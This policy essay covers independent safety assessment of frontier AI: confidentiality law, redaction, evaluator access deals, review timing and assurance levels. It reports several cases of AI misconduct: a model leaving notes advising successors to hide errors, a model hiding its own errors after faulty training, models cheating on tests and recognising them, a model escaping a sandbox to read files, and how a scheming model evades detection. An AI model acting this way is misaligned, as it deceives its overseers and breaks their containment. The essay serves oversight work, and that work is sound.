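Contracts often protect much more than trade secrets. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extended beyond trade secrets. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions. OpenAI kept to this understanding, but an assessor in a serious dispute would have to rely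 on the contract.

A developer can disclose a trade secret to a regulator in confidence and still keep it from competitors, whereas publication destroys the secret permanently. A US federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. US freedom of information law also exempts confidential commercial information from public release. Hackers could still steal the regulator's files, so officials might read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises instead of keeping copies.

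Private assessors need similar precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small group within METR may see. These restrictions limit how many people could leak a secret, but also how many colleagues can check the group's reasoning.

### When compelled disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto argued that the Environmental Protection Agency would be taking its property by publishing safety data and using them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets could be property under the amendment, but held that whether publication was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto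 submitted the data.

From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. Monsanto had relied on that guarantee, so the government would have to pay if it broke the guarantee. Monsanto had no right to compensation for data submitted before then, because the law had not yet promised confidentiality. It also had no right to compensation for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because the new law warned companies that the agency could publish safety data. Monsanto had knowingly submitted those data in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

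A legislature that wants developers to publish their evaluation methods should say so before developers submit them. California, for example, has promised to exempt incident reports from freedom of information requests. If it later published in full the reports it received under that promise, developers could demand compensation for any trade secrets disclosed. A new rule that applied only to future reports would be safer.

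Advance warning of a disclosure rule may not be enough to defeat a takings claim, though. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed it to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the law would take the companies' property, even though they knew the rule and could have stopped selling cigarettes in the state. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. Courts would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or like raisins, and evidence that models can help with weapons or cyberattacks would support the comparison to pesticides.

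xAI has used the takings argument against California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary includes the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether copyright protects any of them. xAI sued just before the law took effect and also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. That ruling left developers with a duty to comply but did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

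A developer that wants to protect a dataset in court may have to explain what makes it special. Requiring the same kind of explanation would also suit redactions. A regulator could investigate a developer's claim that a passage names a supplier no competitor uses, whereas "our training data are confidential" is too vague to check.

### Redaction in the EU, California and Illinois

The EU's AI Act relies on confidential disclosure to officials. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only what is strictly necessary for their work. For general-purpose models, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand access to the model, including its source code. The code of practice lets developers omit sensitive commercial information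 and details that would weaken their safeguards from the summaries they publish. Few outsiders will therefore be able to judge whether officials have understood the information withheld from the public.

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published version. But the developer decides what to redact, and the law does not require it to send the unredacted text to anyone.

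Illinois's SB 315 applies a similar approach to the outside audit, so the state has no explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general could probably obtain it in an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need some other reason to suspect the company, and the evidence might be in the missing passages. New York's verifier bills would solve this problem by letting officials read the full text on request.

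### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

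Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither company denied wanting control over some of what evaluators publish, so the sources' account could still be true.

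On 14 October, METR proposed in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that developers let outsiders study three questions: whether training hides evidence of misbehaviour, whether internal AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Reuters, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

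Anthropic announced most of these terms for METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks, although Anthropic entered it voluntarily and a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

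METR is the only assessor in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. McCandlish said the November report on research speed was separate from this programme, so its heavy redactions are not evidence that Anthropic has broken the new terms.

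Accounts differ on whether METR can see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reported that these would remain off limits, but a shorter version of its report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes them as subjects that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. METR can still use the architecture to reach a conclusion if it can see it but not publish it, but without that access, neither METR nor the public can tell whether the architecture creates a risk.

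OpenAI's November agreements give each assessor a defined task. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

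| Arrangement | Systems | Staff | Length and payment | Who approves publication | Redactions and the right to describe them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold approval; right to describe not reported |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Not reported | Not reported | No approval needed | Assessor can publicly challenge redactions |
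| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Staff encouraged to share information | End date not reported; METR takes no fee | No approval needed | Narrow categories only; METR can publicly challenge them |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Four months; payment not reported | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions | Not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
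| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported | Length not reported; METR takes no fee | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information; OpenAI says assessors can disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Approved models and safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not reported | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions | As for METR |
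| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | OpenAI researchers who use its findings | Not reported | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions | As for METR |

Although METR takes no fee, developers have given it model access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz. The rule could stop Apollo from publishing an employee's honest mistake as fact. But an employee may be the only source for an important fact, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning, and OpenAI could keep such a fact out of the report by refusing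 to confirm it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo might struggle to detect a breach because it cannot examine the data that OpenAI withholds.

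### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Employees with bad news may be unwilling to speak under those conditions. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

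Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reported that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessor's team. It also reported that OpenAI conceded, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

Given these terms, the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet given its assessors the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without getting approval for each one. But the agreements let outsiders examine training data and checkpoints that OpenAI could have withheld. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, so it does more than repeat tests that OpenAI designed.

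An earlier investigation shows why the length of access matters. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. METR thinks a full investigation into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, and that outsiders would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce their behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

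The investigators said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that, apart from the redactions they disclosed, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. A contract that forbids the developer to block a report would not remove that worry.

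### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for communicating with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

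Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

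OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It mentioned a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not say what it was. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

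Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which may be a legitimate reason for its silence. But employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot know what they can safely tell an assessor, so the dismissals could discourage cooperation even if OpenAI's account is true.

Federal trade secret law offers those employees little help. It protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A private assessor such as METR is neither, and much of what it needs to know does not involve a violation. An agreement that brings in assessors should therefore state in writing what staff may discuss with them and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those limits. The evaluators' public letter in September also asked for protection from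 retaliation.

### A finding passes through a redaction request

Suppose an assessor examines 400,000 coding tasks that a developer used to train a model. The assessor finds that 12,000 of them, or 3%, gave full marks to a model that deleted the record of its own errors. The developer had bought all 12,000 from an outside supplier. In tests, the model hid errors 2% of the time before this training and 9% of the time afterwards.

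The developer asks the assessor to remove the entire finding as a trade secret. It has a plausible case for hiding the supplier's name and the number of tasks, because competitors could learn where it buys its data and how much it uses. Its case for hiding the rise from 2% to 9% is much weaker, because knowing this would not help a competitor train a better model. Readers may also learn little about the risk from the supplier's name, but the 3% share would help them judge how easily the developer could remove the faulty tasks.

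| Rule | What the public knows | What the assessor knows | What the authority knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must approve the text | That an assessment took place | Everything in the finding | Only what the public knows |
| The developer can make narrow redactions, which the assessor can publicly challenge | Faulty training tasks probably made the model hide errors more often; some details are missing | Everything in the finding | Only what the public knows |
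| An authority also receives the full report and can reject redactions | The same, plus any details the authority restores | Everything in the finding | Everything in the finding |

If the developer must approve the text, it can remove the whole paragraph, and the assessor has to stay silent. The lowest tier of Anthropic's programme would allow this. If the developer can make only narrow redactions, the assessor could publish the increase and state that the developer had redacted the figure for the amount of faulty data, which readers need to judge how hard the problem is to fix. METR's terms at Anthropic appear to allow such a statement. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, what Apollo could publish would also depend on its source. If it learned about the faulty tasks only from an engineer, it would need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before publishing.

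An authority that receives the full report can act on details the assessor is not free to publish. The supplier may have sold the same tasks to other developers, who would not know that their models had learned to hide errors. An official who knew the supplier's name could warn those developers without making the name public. The official could also decide that the 3% figure is not a trade secret and, after giving the assessed developer a chance to object, order it to publish the figure.

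Such reviews would take time, and officials may be too cautious to overrule a company that threatens to sue. A deadline would help. The assessor could publish the undisputed parts immediately, while the authority had, for example, 20 working days to decide on the rest. If the authority missed the deadline, security redactions would stay in place and commercial ones would lapse unless the developer obtained a court order. Security redactions get more protection because wrongly publishing a method for making a weapon could harm anyone, while wrongly publishing a trade secret mainly harms the company.

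## Keeping checks current when models change every few weeks

A developer can replace a model within the twenty working days it takes to settle a dispute over redactions. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, for about a year from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

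New models are sometimes little better than old ones. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point above Opus 4.6, well within the margin of error. But two models with the same score can have different safeguards and undesirable behaviors, so an assessor can't assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

The table uses Anthropic's 2026 releases to show what this pace would mean if one team of assessors spent six weeks on each model and then moved on to the newest one. It leaves out the Mythos models, which only vetted organisations can use, and the smaller Sonnet models.

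| Model | Released | Review ends | Newest model in the table by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 19 March | Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 28 May | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 9 July | Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 20 August | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 1 October | Opus 5.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | No review | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 12 November | Fable 5.2 |
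| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 24 December | Not yet known |

The team would skip only Fable 5.1, but from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5 each of its reports would describe a model that was no longer the newest. Adding a second team would let every review start on release day, but customers would still use each model for six weeks before anyone published a finding about it.

A yearly audit that tested Anthropic's newest models on 1 July would have covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the auditors could also have reviewed the records for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But the audit would have missed the four models Anthropic released in the next 19 weeks.

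### What a hurried test misses

Some evaluators now get days to test a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage limit stops them from running large tests in that time.

Suppose a tester can run a model through a long hacking task ten times a day. That allows 30 attempts in three days and 300 in six working weeks. If the model fails every time, 30 attempts rule out a true success rate above 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, and 300 attempts rule out a rate above 1%. Even a 1% success rate is high for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

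A tester in a hurry will probably also reuse the harness she built for the last model, although the new model might do better with different tools. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that even a thorough test can prove only the minimum a model is able to do, not the maximum.

Odd results take time to investigate. A team without time to check whether GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, for example, could easily have published the highest of METR's three estimates. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise tests, so evaluators will have more such results to explain.

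Harder tests can take longer to prepare than a model remains among the most capable. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a cybersecurity benchmark that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would stop being useful as a test once someone published or fixed it.

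Assessors can save effort by checking the developer's experiments instead of repeating them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to do the same, so outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. But the review took several weeks, and the assessors had to work from the records OpenAI gave them.

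### Choosing when to review

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. A company's security, safety culture and incident procedures change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. New releases and serious incidents need their own reviews, and software can monitor day-to-day changes in how a model behaves.

| Approach | Delay | Blind spot | Sensible trigger |
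|---|---|---|---|
| Review before each release | Up to the full length of the review | Harm during training or internal use | A model near a danger threshold, or a new kind of safeguard |
| Review after a stated change | None for minor updates | Small changes that add up; changes nobody reports | A set gain in ability since the last full review, or new tools |
| Yearly review of company processes | None | How a particular model behaves | A fixed date, or a serious incident |
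| Continuous monitoring | None | Misconduct the monitor doesn't recognise | Always on, with an alert above a stated rate |
| Embedded evaluators from training onward | Little, if they work alongside the training | Anything outside the agreed scope | The start of a large training run |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a capability threshold, or when the developer uses new kinds of safeguards. Limiting outside review to these cases would reserve scarce assessors for the riskiest models. However, the developer would usually judge whether a model was close to a threshold from its own tests, so a weak internal test could prevent the outside review that might have exposed the weakness.

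In early advice on timing, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed more specific triggers:

- a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release;
- the developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding web search or letting customers fine-tune the model;
- outsiders invent something that makes existing models more capable, such as better software for running agents.

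Whether a review trigger ever applies can depend on which earlier model it uses for comparison. Suppose a rule requires a full review when a model gains three points on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 points more than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 gained another 2.0, and Fable 5 another 2.7. If the rule compares each model with the one before, none of them needs a review. If it compares each with the last model that had a full review, and that was Opus 4.6, Fable 5 needs one because it scored almost 5.5 points more. The second version is better, and it removes the incentive to avoid review by splitting a large improvement into several small releases.

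Continuous monitoring doesn't delay a release, but its results can be hard to interpret. In the system card covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the same ceiling it had given for Opus 5. The true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between the two models without changing that statement, so developers should publish how many cases they found and how many completions they monitored. An external testing partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which is a good reason to keep external tests alongside monitoring.

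### Assessing a model during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint may come too late to detect scheming, which Apollo defines as covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while hiding intentions or abilities. To escape detection, a scheming model must avoid obviously bad behaviour whenever its developer could notice, and its reasoning must be too hard to understand for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Halfway through training, a model may meet only one of these conditions, so testing an earlier checkpoint could reveal scheming that would go undetected in the finished model.

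Apollo admits it is very uncertain about this, and that nobody yet knows the right way to test for scheming. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But training does produce evidence worth examining. UA.News reported that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this finding itself, so the case better supports examining training than requiring outsiders to do it.

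Outsiders could begin by testing intermediate checkpoints, which requires no access to the training data. With more access, they could inspect the data and the rewards the model received. They could also read a log of what the developer's staff noticed during training and what they changed in response.

The log matters because repeated repairs can make a test meaningless. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, criticised the process described in the Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. A developer who keeps retraining until the model passes will always release a model that passes, even if the underlying fault remains. If a test misses a fault 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, a developer who tests ten faulty checkpoints has about a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. Assessors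 should therefore keep some tests that the developer never sees or uses to guide training.

Tests of a finished model delay its release because they cannot begin until it is nearly ready. Apollo expects assessments during training to avoid this delay because they run in parallel. This is the best practical argument for embedded evaluators, even for someone who doubts that scheming will occur.

Embedding evaluators in a lab also has limits. OpenAI restricts Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, so Apollo may miss a fault that appears in another training run. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Financial auditors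 also check only samples, which can work well if the auditor chooses the sample and says what it left out.

Working inside a company for a long time can also weaken an assessor's independence, especially if the assessor does other business with the company. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator when the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

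### Findings that expire

An accurate finding can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the model. The finding would lapse if one of these changed materially. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule. An airline, for example, must apply to amend its certificate if a change in its operations means it no longer meets the requirements.

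In November, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). Suppose an assessor had published these four hypothetical findings about Fable 5.1 in October.

| Finding | Condition | After the update on 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stopped 98 of 100 dangerous biology requests | Anthropic keeps the same filters and settings | Lapses, because Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests |
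| With its safeguards off, the model could not break into a simulated company network | Same model version | Lapses, because the underlying model is new |
| The older Opus model that answers blocked requests gave no dangerous help | Same Opus model, with the same safeguards | Holds if Anthropic confirms that neither has changed |
| Staff could shut the service down within an hour | Same procedure, for at most 12 months | Holds |

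The first finding may still be true. For example, Fable 5.1 might have blocked 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous, while Fable 5.2 blocks only 450 of them. If all the requests it now allows are harmless, customers get better service with no loss of protection. If blocks fell by the same proportion for both kinds, 55 dangerous requests now get through. The total number of blocks is the same in both cases, so somebody has to repeat the test to find out which happened.

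The second finding needs a new test for a similar reason. Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but performed about as well as Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so one new test of that model would cover both, but their safeguards need separate tests. The assessor would repeat two of the four tests, or three if Anthropic had changed the older Opus model, and mark the affected findings as lapsed until those tests were done.

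This arrangement needs agreement on which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that none exists yet. If every minor correction cancels a finding, developers may delay useful fixes to keep their good results. If too few changes cancel it, a finding can remain in force after it no longer describes the system. The assessor should set the conditions for cancelling a finding before seeing the next version, and the developer should give notice of planned changes. Each finding also needs an expiry date, because a new tool from another company can make a model more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing.

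### The cost of waiting

If only one company had to wait six weeks before each release, it would lose most of a typical seven-week lead. A rule that covered all the leading American developers would remove this disadvantage among them, though foreign rivals could still catch up. In Epoch AI's table, the highest-scoring Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, reached 153.2 points in May 2026, six months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4. A six-week wait would have used up about a quarter of that lead. If there were enough assessors to review several models at once, the delays would not add up, and every release would come six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

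Delay also holds back useful products and fixes. If the requests that Fable 5.2 no longer blocks are mostly harmless, a six-week wait would keep frustrating customers for no benefit. Anthropic also says Mythos 5.2 developed a way to predict the structure of the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Releasing a model first to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, could preserve some of these benefits during a review.

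Urgent repairs should not have to wait for the assessor. If users discover how to get past a model's biological safeguards, the developer should fix the problem immediately and tell the assessor the same day. This exemption should cover only changes that tighten safeguards without changing the model's abilities. Otherwise a developer could label a major upgrade a security fix. Retraining the model to close the gap might also change its behaviour in other areas, so the assessor should run a short set of standard tests soon afterwards.

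### Models used only inside the company

California, New York and Illinois require a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it. Yet the Illinois law defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, which can occur before deployment (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three ways an unreleased model could harm the public. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it from sale, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. After the Hugging Face break-in, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm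 during training or internal evals already."

Large developers must send state officials quarterly summaries of internal risk, which partly fills this gap. But Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within 60 days, so staff could start using several models before officials received the next summary.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo goes further than these laws in one respect. According to Mowshowitz, one of the four claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. However, the agreement is temporary and voluntary.

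METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before using a model widely inside the company. A law could require that test before a model can change the company's code or work for hours without supervision. The developer would send the results to the authority in confidence, since publishing them could reveal a product to rivals months early. When it released the model, the developer would have to publish the date wide internal use began, so that outsiders could see how long the company had relied on the model before making it public.

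## Stating the finding as an opinion, an assurance level or a grade

An assessor has to word its finding so that an official, an insurer or a customer can use it. Financial auditors write an opinion in one of four standard forms. An assurance level shows how much the assessor checked directly and how much it took on trust. A grade reduces the finding to a letter or number so that readers can compare companies or models.

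### The four audit opinions

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor judges whether the accounts follow the accounting rules. In a clean opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts are fair in all important respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor concludes that they are fair except for a particular problem, which the auditor describes. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence to judge the accounts as a whole gives no opinion and explains why.

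AI assessors could use the same forms. Suppose a developer claims it ran all eight tests in its safety framework before releasing a model.

| Opinion | What the assessor found |
|---|---|
| Clean | The developer ran all eight tests before release |
| Qualified | It ran seven before release, but finished the biological test two weeks afterwards |
| Adverse | It ran only two before release |
| No opinion | It withheld the records of most of the tests |

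Declining to give an opinion would be a useful option when a developer withholds evidence. Without that option, an assessor might write a vague, mildly positive report about the little it saw. An assessor that has seen the evidence but is not allowed to publish it can still give an opinion. It can also use its right to describe redactions to explain what readers are missing.

A developer could get a clean opinion on an unsafe model, just as a company can get one on accounts that show a huge loss. Opinions also do little to help readers compare companies, since almost every large listed company gets a clean one. Financial auditors at least apply shared accounting rules, but each AI developer writes its own framework, so two clean opinions could refer to very different promises.

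### The AI Assurance Levels

Accountants offer two main degrees of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the lowest of which resembles limited assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough, and the dates for the higher levels are forecasts made in January 2026.

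| Level | Length | What the assessor can examine | What it takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety and incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
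| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

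An AAL-1 assessor runs its own tests and can find obvious dangers or glaring gaps between a company's policy and its documents. At AAL-2, it also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but not an undisclosed training run. An AAL-3 team follows major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, several independent teams assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

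The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2 but probably too narrow, since that level requires a broad look at company practices. The paper's forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. It calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of the time.

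Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, which could be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available. If a law requires only "an audit", a developer could satisfy it with a three-week check, so the law should also state a minimum assurance level.

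People could mistake the assurance level for a safety score. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, while an AAL-1 audit of a competitor finds no problems because the assessor had three weeks and saw one model. A buyer who assumed that 3 was better than 1 might choose the more dangerous product. Assessors should therefore state the conclusion before the level. They could also give each claim its own level, since the same assessor might test a company's filters thoroughly but accept its account of how it protects the model weights.

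A low-level finding can also be true but misleading. An assessor might show that a company's main product is well controlled, while its staff use a riskier model the assessor never saw. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is one reason they want audits to cover whole companies.

### Existing grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

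- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release;
- current harms (9), such as benchmark results, privacy and military use;
- safety frameworks (4);
- existential safety (4), which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability (4), mainly protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing (10), including reports of incidents and positions on regulation.

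Seven experts reviewed the evidence, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). Meta received a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral each received an F.

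The six areas have equal weight, so the four indicators for existential safety together count as much as the ten for information sharing. Within an area, each expert decides how much each indicator matters. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the experts or an average of an A and an F.

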